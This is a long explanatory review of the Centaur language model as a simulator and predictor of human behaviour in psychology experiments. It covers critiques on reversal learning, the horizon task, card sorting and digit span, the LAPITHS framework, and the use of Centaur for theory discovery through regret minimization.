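In each game of the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices between two slot machines. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile with six free choices, because the player has time to use what they learn, but it doesn't have this benefit with only one.

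Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 in each group. The team used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. They chose 3 points and could rule out a larger difference (P = 0.02). But 3 points is slightly more than one standard deviation, and the observed gap of 1.34 points is nearly half of one. The result shows that Centaur's earnings are in the human range, but not that they closely match people's earnings.

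The team also estimated an information bonus for each run, the extra value a player seems to place on the machine they know less about. Centaur's bonuses were similar to people's. The team calls this notable because many language models show no such directed exploration.

In the two-step task, some people mostly repeat rewarded choices, some mostly use the structure of the game, and some mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same range, with one cluster at each end. Simulations need this variety because a model that always behaved like the average participant would be useless for planning how many people a study needs. The evidence in the main text is a plot of the distributions for people and Centaur, with no statistical test of how close they are.

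### A reversal that often fails to happen

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur through three tasks, each time letting it pick options with the probabilities that it assigned to them.

| Task | In Psych-101? | Compared with | Centaur's predictions | Centaur on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | A similar version | A simulated player | Better than Llama's | Weak reversal, none in some runs |
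| Horizon task | Yes | 31 people | About as good as the cognitive model's | No human-like horizon effect |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | No | 375 people, a fifth of them for testing | Worse than the cognitive model's | Less accurate, more errors |

In the reversal task, machine 1 paid out 80% of the time and machine 2 paid out 20% for the first 50 trials, and the odds swapped for the second half. The researchers ran each model with 32 random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws), and treated each seed as one simulated participant.

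On average, Centaur moved only slightly away from machine 1 after the swap. In some runs it kept choosing machine 1 to the end. In others it chose machine 1 between 40% and 60% of the time, which looks more like guessing than learning. In the runs that never changed, Centaur's early repetitions may have reinforced themselves, but the study did not test that explanation.

The comparison data came from a Rescorla–Wagner model with settings the researchers had chosen, not from people. Its learning rate of 0.5 lets it adapt within a few trials. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 for the two machines, it picks the better one about 82% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that Centaur differs from this particular learner. Earlier studies found that people reverse after several trials, so runs with no reversal look wrong. But without human data for the same 100 trials, the experiment can't show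 how many people would also have missed the swap.

Llama predicted the simulated player's choices less accurately than Centaur but reversed more convincingly on its own. The supplement describes the comparison models as the Instruct versions of Llama, which are assistants, while Centaur was built on the base version, so this result doesn't establish that fine-tuning damaged Llama's ability to adapt. An assistant that tries to earn points should leave a machine that stops giving them, so Llama's reversal may reflect good play more than likeness to people. A fair test of the fine-tuning would need the base model.

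### Two results on the same task

For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur the same games that the 31 participants in the original study had played, and measured how often each player chose the machine with the higher true average. In long games, which have six free choices, people are more likely than in short games to pass up the machine that looks better at first. They then choose the better machine more and more often as the game goes on. Centaur showed neither a human-like difference between short and long games nor a comparable improvement within the long ones.

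This result and the Nature paper's seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. Players can earn similar total rewards even if their choices change in different ways during a game. For example, one person might pick the better machine 60% of the time on the first free choice and 68%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 84% of the time on the next five. Someone who picks it 74% of the time on every choice has the same average and would earn about the same, but shows no sign of exploring first and using the knowledge later.

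The horizon effect is a change in exploration between games with one free choice and games with six. A player with the same information bonus in both kinds of game could match people's overall level of exploration without showing any horizon effect. So both teams may be right. Centaur may explore about as much as people do without adjusting to how many choices remain.

Applying both sets of measures to the same simulated runs would test this explanation. Differences between the human samples could also contribute, since Psych-101 contains several horizon experiments, not just the original one.

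If the explanation holds, it bears on the dispute over instructions. A player can learn how many free choices are coming only from the text, not from the rewards or earlier choices in the game. If Centaur fails to adjust to that number, it would be making too little use of a stated fact, even though nothing in the text contradicts it.

### Sorting cards

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches each new card to one of four key cards that stay on display: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue balls. A card with one blue cross matches the triangle by number, the balls by colour and the crosses by shape. After each choice, the player reads either "REPEAT", which means the rule was right, or "SWITCH". The correct rule changes from time to time.

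Players make a perseveration error when they stick with a rule after "SWITCH", and a set-loss error when they drop a rule after "REPEAT". Centaur made substantially more of both errors than people did, and its overall accuracy was lower.

The cognitive model for this task behaved more like people than Centaur did. It keeps a weight for each of the three rules and adjusts the weights after feedback. With the fitted settings, a single "REPEAT" raises a rule's weight from one third to about 0.98. If a "SWITCH" comes next, all three weights return to roughly one third, and the model searches again.

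The cognitive model's parameters were fitted to about 300 other people doing the same test, whereas Centaur had never trained on it, so it is not very surprising that Centaur did worse. Its errors are still a problem for anyone who wants to try out new experiments on it, because it will not have trained on those either.

### 256 digits and one millisecond

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues took the simpler approach of making familiar tasks too hard for people, to see whether Centaur would fail as people do.

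One of these tasks was digit span, in which people repeat a list of digits from memory. Most people can repeat about seven. Bowers (2025) reported in a series of posts that when the Bristol group varied the length of the lists, Centaur showed no human-like limit and sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly.

A person's memory would fail long before the end of such a list, so even occasional success sets Centaur apart from people. If Centaur got just one in ten of these lists entirely right, and had the same chance of getting each digit right, that chance would have to be about 99.1%.

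Centaur probably reproduces the 256 digits by copying them with its attention mechanism, since they stay in its input while it answers. Participants in the original experiment could no longer see or hear the digits when they answered. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of Centaur, points out that nobody has given people the text-only versions of the experiments that Centaur processes. A person who could reread the list could also copy 256 digits, so the text version of digit span doesn't test memory. Centaur can imitate human forgetting on it only by learning how often people made mistakes on lists of the lengths in its training data.

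The other task measures reaction time. People press the key that matches a signal as quickly as they can, which takes them a few hundred milliseconds. According to Bowers, Centaur predicted these times very badly and could respond accurately in 1 millisecond "when asked". A model with 70 billion parameters needs longer than that to produce one token, so the figure must be a time written in the text, not a measured speed.

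This does not conflict with the Nature paper's result on response times, which relied on Centaur's uncertainty about each choice. Centaur did not have to produce any times itself.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues refer to "simple experimental manipulations and/or absurd instructions". The simple manipulations are stronger evidence than the absurd instructions. Memory researchers routinely change the length of a list, so the digit test is a clear counterexample to the Nature paper's claim about "any experiment", although it is little evidence about choices between gambles or slot machines, where memory for long lists hardly matters. The 1-millisecond test is easier to dispute. One could reply that asking for such a fast response falls outside any sensible use of the model, and that going along with an impossible request reveals little about how it handles possible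 ones.

### Centaur in place of participants

Binz and colleagues propose using Centaur to try out studies before recruiting anyone, for example to find the design that produces the largest effect or to estimate how many participants are needed to detect it. But Namazova and colleagues' simulations suggest that a team trying out the horizon task on Centaur would have found no human-like horizon effect, and might have abandoned a design that works well with people.

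Two evaluations from 2026 are more encouraging. The first, *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), compared Centaur and three general-purpose models from 2025 with 97 people on three short tasks: the card-sorting test, the Iowa gambling task, and an information-sampling task in which players pay to uncover numbers before guessing which of two rows has the higher average. Rmus and her co-author Thomas Griffiths also worked on the Nature paper.

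The researchers measured features of how players approached each task, such as how often they stayed with a deck after a win or how many numbers they uncovered. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d between a model and people, ignoring the sign, and then averaged the results. Lower values mean more human-like behavior.

| Model | Information sampling | Iowa gambling task | Card sorting | Average |
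|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

Centaur is clearly the closest to people overall. According to the paper, it was closer than the other three on every task, but by this measure Claude was closer on card sorting. On a second measure, which compares the whole distributions, Centaur was slightly closer on card sorting (0.56 against Claude's 0.61). Card sorting was Centaur's weakest task on both measures, which agrees with the earlier result.

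Rmus and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell people from language models by these features. It classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with at most 8% for the three general-purpose models. However, the classifier was trained on runs from other models, and one trained on Centaur's runs might well catch more of them. The tasks also had at most ten rounds each, which leaves little time for a run to drift; in the reversal task, the trouble appeared only after 50 trials.

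The same study tried to fix the gap between prediction and simulation during training. Its process-level fine-tuning lets a model play through a whole task and penalises it if the run looks unlike a human one:

loss = error on single choices + λ Σ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here fₖ is a feature of the model's run, such as its tendency to repeat a choice; μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature among people; and λ and wₖ set how much the penalties count. Adding the penalties reduced the distance from people to an average of 0.22 across five models. But when the researchers tested these models on a different task from the one used in training, the distance rose to 0.66, which is worse than Centaur's 0.44. Training on many experiments seems to have given Centaur a benefit that a correction trained on one task doesn't provide.

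In the second evaluation, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) used Centaur as the only source of data for an automated search for psychological theories. The research team again includes some of Centaur's makers. In each of 25 cycles, an AI agent designed experiments for which two rival theories made different predictions, Centaur answered as 25 simulated participants, and the agents kept the theory that fitted the answers better and rewrote the other. This produced roughly 120,000 simulated choices in about a day on one graphics processor.

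The task was to choose between two products using up to five cues of differing reliability. The search began with the two rules from the expert-ratings task: follow the most reliable cue on which the products differ, or choose the product that more cues favour. The best theory the search found combines familiar ideas. People go through the cues in order of reliability and stop at the first one on which the products differ enough. If no difference is large enough, they choose by a weighted sum of the cues.

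The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, comparing the predicted and actual share of people who chose each product. The best theory found with Centaur had a mean squared error of 0.021, or a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The two starting theories were off by about 33 and 40 points. Theories found by running the same search on people did slightly better, at about 13 points, but they had an advantage because that search had used these ten experiments.

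The result is impressive for a simulator with known flaws. Jagadish and colleagues argue that searching for theories requires a less accurate simulator than estimating the size of an effect does. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose the first product and its rival predicts 40%. If the real figure is 75% and Centaur's is 65%, Centaur is off by ten points, but its figure is still closer to the better theory's prediction. A researcher who used the 65% to plan the size of a study would carry the ten-point error into the plan.

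The researchers acknowledge that the task also suited Centaur unusually well. Psych-101 contains a simpler version of it, players receive no feedback, and each choice is independent of the ones before. Unlike in a reversal task, a strange choice by Centaur could not change its later rewards or the choices it faced next. The paper reports only one run of the search, and the search's two starting theories are easy to beat. A simple weighted sum of all the cues would have been a harder comparison, especially since the best theories found with people were variants of that sum. The researchers recommend switching to human participants once the rival theories make similar predictions or the experiments move too far from Centaur's training data.

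This advice is more cautious than the claim in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) that models like Centaur generate data "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior". The claim holds for some short or familiar tasks, but not for card sorting or long runs of the reversal task.

Simulating a particular person is harder still. At the start of a simulation, Centaur has no information about whose behaviour to produce, and Psych-101 does not link a person's data across experiments. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses this with a new dataset in which the same people complete several tasks. A model trained on it used a person's behaviour in one task to improve its predictions of their choices in another, even for people it had not trained on and for tasks of a different kind. A simulation could therefore start from a real person's record in an earlier task, although better predictions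 alone would not keep it from drifting.

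## Can a model that predicts behaviour explain the mind?

Binz and colleagues claim less in their Nature paper than the debate about it might suggest. They present Centaur as a computational model that predicts and simulates behaviour across many kinds of experiment. They call such a model an important step towards a unified theory of cognition, and in their closing sentence they leave the task of translating the model into a theory to future research.

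Helmholtz Munich made a bolder claim in its press release, writing that earlier models could either explain thought transparently or predict behaviour reliably, and that Centaur does both. The evidence in the paper supports only the claim about prediction, because nobody can read an explanation from Centaur's billions of weights. According to *Not Even Wrong*, the preprint also went further than the published paper, presenting Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition.

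### Unified theories and the cognitive decathlon

In 1973, Allen Newell complained that psychology had produced many isolated findings and a separate small model for each. He wanted a single set of mechanisms that would account for many findings at once. Such a theory is appealing because its parts constrain one another, which makes it hard to defend a mechanism that works in only one experiment. For example, if memories fade at a certain rate in the theory's account of how people forget words, they must also fade at that rate when people do mental arithmetic or learn which slot machine pays.

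After Newell proposed unified models of cognition, some researchers feared that specialists would attack any such model as an intrusion on their field. One suggestion for testing the models fairly was a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival models are tested on ten experiments and the one with the best total score wins. Binz and colleagues describe their work as equivalent to 16 decathlons and report that Centaur won every one.

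The comparison to a decathlon is loose, because decathletes all enter the same ten events, while Centaur mostly faced specialists. Hardly any of its rivals had to apply the same assumptions across experiments. The other generalists were language models such as Llama. *Not Even Wrong* criticises the absence of models based on Soar, ACT-R and other cognitive architectures. The number 16 also seems to come from dividing all 160 experiments by ten, although the cognitive models cover most, but not all, of them. Beating specialists at their own events is still an achievement for a generalist, but scoring models on prediction gives no credit for a better account of the mind.

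### Three objections from Bowers and colleagues

Bowers and colleagues value Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models. Their quarrel is with what Binz's team concludes from Centaur.

Critics first object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail. Psychologists often learn most from particular effects, which an average score can hide. This objection grew stronger when Centaur showed no human-like horizon effect in later simulations by Namazova and colleagues. Further testing could in principle answer the objection.

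They also argue that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, which is why it can sometimes repeat 256 digits. An engineer might fix that too, for instance by restricting how much earlier text the model can use.

Their last objection is that even if Centaur behaved like a person under every manipulation, it would be unclear what anyone had learned. For example, a version of Centaur that lost track after seven digits would match people without explaining why people lose track. Further behavioural tests cannot answer this objection, because it already assumes that Centaur would pass them.

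### A model of behaviour without cognition?

*Not Even Wrong* develops that last point. Its nine authors include Christian Lebiere, who co-wrote the 2003 article that turned Newell's criteria into a formal test, so they write as advocates of the older approach. They argue that a unified theory has to unify mechanisms, such as memory retrieval or the updating of values. Centaur proposes no such mechanisms, so they conclude that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", and they see no path from the present model to a unified theory.

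Critics of Centaur also argue that a theory should rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall over time, or people to recall long lists better than short ones. A model trained like Centaur could reproduce either pattern if its training data contained it.

This criticism of the method is fair, but it is weaker when applied to the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and some are wrong, as in card sorting. If a model that assumes memory fades makes a wrong prediction, a researcher can question that assumption. If Centaur does, the fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the architecture or any of 70 billion weights, none of which corresponds to a psychological assumption. Centaur's predictions can therefore be wrong without disproving any idea about the mind, which is the problem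 the commentary's title refers to.

The two sides also disagree about how many of Newell's twelve criteria for a theory of mind Centaur meets. *Not Even Wrong* says the Nature paper's supplement calls Centaur the first model to satisfy most of them. The commentary's own table gives the trained model a clear "yes" on only three: using vast knowledge, behaving robustly (which it says is hard to judge) and using language. Among other things, the commentary denies that Centaur learns from its environment in the usual sense, because its weights don't change after training.

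Whether Centaur learns depends on what counts as learning. Its predictions change as it reads more of a session, which researchers call in-context learning. But the change lasts only while that session's text is in its input, so Centaur, unlike a person, doesn't remember the first session when it starts a second.

### Similar choices, different processes

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a paper by Matteo Da Pelo, Antonio Lieto and three other researchers in Italy, argues against inferring a similar process from similar output. The researchers warn of an "ascription fallacy", in which people see an AI system produce human-like output and credit it with the process that explains that output in humans. An aeroplane flies, but its engines do not explain how a bird does. Similarly, different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so the choices alone can't identify the mechanism.

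LAPITHS, their framework, combines this argument with a scoring system and a set of experiments. The scoring system, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, adds up three marks between 0 and 1:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × performance match

They applied it to Centaur on the two-step task, the game with the spaceships and planets. For structure, they took four requirements from the standard theory of how people do the task:

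| Requirement | Weight | Does Centaur meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learns step by step from feedback | 1/3 | No |
| Plans with the odds of reaching each planet | 1/3 | No |
| Keeps information until the outcome arrives | 1/6 | Yes |
| Has a memory limited to a few items | 1/6 | No |

This gives a structure mark of 0.17. Centaur gets 0.37 for generality, since it handles numbers, reasoning and language but not vision or movement, and 0.96 for how well it matches human performance. The weighted total is 0.42, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.51 when the researchers varied the weights by 30%.

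The score is less objective than it looks. Half of it is a mark for structure, which compares Centaur with one theory of the task, and that theory might be wrong. The study also judges whether Centaur meets the requirements from its design, without examining what happens inside the network as it reads a transcript. It marks Centaur down on learning because the model's weights stay fixed during the game. But a Rescorla–Wagner model also has a fixed learning rate, and it learns by updating the running value of each option. Centaur might track something similar in its internal representations.

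A 2025 paper gives some reason to look inside Centaur. Binz lists it, under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, in *Max Planck Research Group Leader*, his application to the institute where he now heads a group. Temporal difference learning updates values from prediction errors, much as the standard theory says people do. Binz wants to use sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out interpretable features in a network, to find a meaning for every neuron in Centaur. Until somebody does this, any claim about whether Centaur plans is a guess.

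The performance mark also penalises Centaur for being too accurate. The researchers used a cognitive model's prediction error, 0.58, as the human baseline, and they mark Centaur down for differing from it by 0.07, even though Centaur's error is lower. By this formula, Centaur would have earned a perfect accuracy mark by predicting people less well. The effect on the total is only about 0.01, but the flaw shows how hard it is to reduce this question to a score.

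### A test that gave away the answers

The LAPITHS researchers also tried to show that language models without Centaur's training can match its predictions. They gave five general-purpose models a file about the two-step task through retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text and adds it to a model's input. For each of 300 human decisions, they asked a model 150 times what it would choose and used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice.

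| Model | NLL with outcomes in the file | NLL without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | – |

Centaur's published score is 0.51 and an even guess gets 0.69, so the scores in the first column are nearly tied. But the file listed, for every trial, which planet each ship would reach and which aliens would give treasure. Neither human players nor Centaur could know this before choosing. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards from the file, the two models they retested did little better than chance.

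The result therefore does not show that a similar fit is easy to get. The second column also does not show that general-purpose models can't predict people, because they were instructed to consider only the reward file when choosing. A fair comparison would give each model the transcripts that Centaur reads, including the person's earlier choices.

Their brain-imaging comparison has a similar weakness. They asked language models to write down an activation value for each of 14 brain regions after every decision, and the average correlation with the human values was between 0.86 and 0.93. But their instructions included an example set of values. Some regions are consistently more active than others in this task, so a model could score well by copying the example with small changes. The researchers acknowledge that part of the agreement may come from this, and they say their values can't be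 compared directly with Centaur's peak correlation of about 0.37. Their results do show that a high correlation across regions can be easy to get, which is a reason to be cautious about such measures in general.

As a matter of logic, similar choices can come from different processes. The philosophical argument therefore does not depend on these experiments, and it would hold even if no other model predicted behaviour nearly as well as Centaur.

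### A predictor as a tool for building theories

Centaur's lead author, Binz, accepts much of this. *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, his proposal for a 2026 European research grant, describes Centaur as "not explanatory in itself". In his Max Planck application, he says his main goal is to "bring cognition back into Centaur" by building assumptions about memory, learning and planning into the model. The grant proposal also includes a direct check on the problem of similar output. Researchers would generate behaviour from models with known mechanisms, then see whether they can recover those mechanisms from the behaviour alone.

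The strongest defence of Centaur is that it can help people find an explanation even if it isn't one itself. A theorist whose model predicts 70% of choices can't tell whether the other 30% are noise or something the theory has missed. A better predictor can show that some of those choices are predictable, and which ones to examine.

Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a method in 2020, under the name scientific regret minimization. For each response, the researcher compares the probabilities that the two models gave to what the person did:

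Δ = ln p(reference model) − ln p(cognitive model)

If the reference model gave the response a probability of 0.9 and the cognitive model gave it 0.2, Δ is 1.5, and the cognitive model fails to capture something predictable. If both gave it 0.2, Δ is 0, and the response may be noise. The researcher looks for a pattern in the responses with a high Δ, revises the cognitive model and repeats the comparison. Training the reference model used to require a very large dataset for each task. Centaur is already trained, so it could make the method available for small studies.

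### The Nature case study

Binz and colleagues tried this on the expert-ratings task. Each person made 96 choices between two products, and the team used data only from people it had left out of Centaur's training.

They started with three strategies from the original study. Each multiplies the ratings by a set of weights, adds the results and favours the product with the higher total. A parameter β, fitted to each person, sets how consistently the person follows the totals. The table applies the strategies to the earlier example, in which the first and fourth experts approve of product A and the last three approve of product B. The weighted-additive strategy weights each expert by how often that expert is right.

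| Strategy | Weights | Total for A | Total for B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | B |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.875 | A |

The take-the-best weights shrink so fast that the lower experts together can never outvote the best one on whom the products differ.

The team then asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, to explain participants' behaviour from the transcripts. One of its suggestions was that people first count the approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers wrote this rule as a model and compared it with the others using the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

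AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the probability the model assigns to all the observed choices together, and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower score is better. Each extra parameter adds 2 points, so it improves the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable.

The rule from DeepSeek-R1 had an AIC of 181.7, better than the three older strategies but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. (Guessing at random on one person's 96 choices gives about 133, and a fitted model can hardly do worse, so these figures must be totals over several people.) The team looked at the ten responses where Centaur most outperformed the rule. In all ten, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals but the backing of a better expert, like someone who picks A in the table. The rule's strict order, with the number of approvals first and the quality of the experts second, was evidently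 wrong.

They replaced it with a blend:

weights = σ × (take-the-best weights) + (1 − σ) × (equal weights)

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. At σ = 0.9, the weights become 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and A wins by 1.21 to 1.09. At any σ below 0.8, B wins. This two-parameter model reached an AIC of 71.7, level with Centaur, and anyone can read it.

In the main comparison, which gave Centaur its headline lead, the cognitive model for this task had to use the same parameters for everybody and did much worse than Centaur. Here the team fitted the models to each person, and a very simple one matched Centaur. Some of the improvement came from the better rule, but some probably came from letting the parameters differ between people.

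### What the readable model explains

The team concludes that people combine heuristics, "as opposed to following a weighted-additive strategy". That contrast is too sharp mathematically, because a blend of two sets of weights is itself a set of weights. The winning model is therefore also a weighted sum, with weights that vary between people. Someone who mixes two rules of thumb would make the same choices as someone who adds up the ratings with personal weights. The case study counts against the particular weights in the older model, but it doesn't show which of these two strategies people use.

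A readable model is therefore not necessarily the right explanation, and the warning about similar output applies to small cognitive models as well as to Centaur. Other kinds of data could help. A person who relies on the best expert can often stop after reading one rating, whereas a weighted sum needs all four, so eye movements might show which strategy the person is using. *Not Even Wrong* criticises the Nature paper for using no data of this kind.

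The evidence for the blend is also weak. The dataset has fewer than 100 participants and about a tenth of it was set aside for testing, so the analysis covers at most ten people. The team found the pattern in these people's responses and then scored the new model on the same responses. AIC penalises extra parameters, but it doesn't correct for choosing a formula after seeing the data. The team estimates a 0.83 probability that the blend is the most common strategy in the group, which is encouraging but far from decisive.

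It is unclear how much Centaur contributed. With an NLL of 0.06, it predicts almost every choice in this task well, so it was bound to get right nearly every response that the DeepSeek-R1 rule got badly wrong. Listing the rule's worst errors might have revealed the same pattern without any reference model. Centaur should be more useful in noisier tasks, where a researcher can't assume that an error reflects a flaw in the model being tested rather than noise.

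*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to inspect responses and revise a cognitive model. The researchers gave it the cognitive model's code and every response with a Δ of at least 0.05, and asked for an improved version. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7, and the best model reached 71.73. The average is a better guide to what a single run would produce, because the best model was picked from 30 runs and judged on the same data that guided them. One of the best models gives extra weight to the top expert, and the researchers describe it as a bridge between take-the-best and the weighted-additive strategy. The Nature paper had called a model with almost the same AIC an alternative to the weighted-additive strategy.

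### Would shortcuts spoil the method?

Liu and Ding's results and the tests of choice history raise a problem for this use of Centaur. A high Δ means that something in the transcript, not necessarily the task, made the response predictable.

Suppose a person tends to repeat the last key they pressed when the experts' ratings favour neither product. A cognitive model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Centaur, which uses the person's earlier choices, gives the repeated key 0.8, so Δ is 0.47, far above the automated method's threshold. Qwen3 then has to account for the response, but the function it can rewrite takes only the ratings as input, not earlier choices. It therefore cannot add the rule "repeats the last key", and may produce a rule about the experts instead.

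This probably did little harm in the case study. With only the choice history, Centaur did no better than guessing on the expert ratings, and the blend matched Centaur without using the order of the choices. Centaur may well have used earlier choices to work out which experts a person trusts, but fitting σ to each person does the same thing.

The risk is greater for the gambles in choices13k, where history alone provides about half of Centaur's improvement over guessing. Some of that half will reflect a stable attitude to risk, which belongs in a theory of choice, and some may reflect habit. Researchers could keep simple habits from showing up as failures of the theory by fitting the cognitive model to each person and adding a term for repetition before they compute Δ.

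Centaur's weaknesses also limit the method, which can't reveal a regularity that Centaur doesn't capture. In card sorting, where a cognitive model already predicts people better than Centaur does, comparing the two may reveal little about what the cognitive model is missing.

A false lead does not have to produce a false theory, because a readable model makes its own predictions, which researchers can test on new people without Centaur. The case study did not include such a test, but Jagadish and colleagues did test the theories they found with simulated participants this way.
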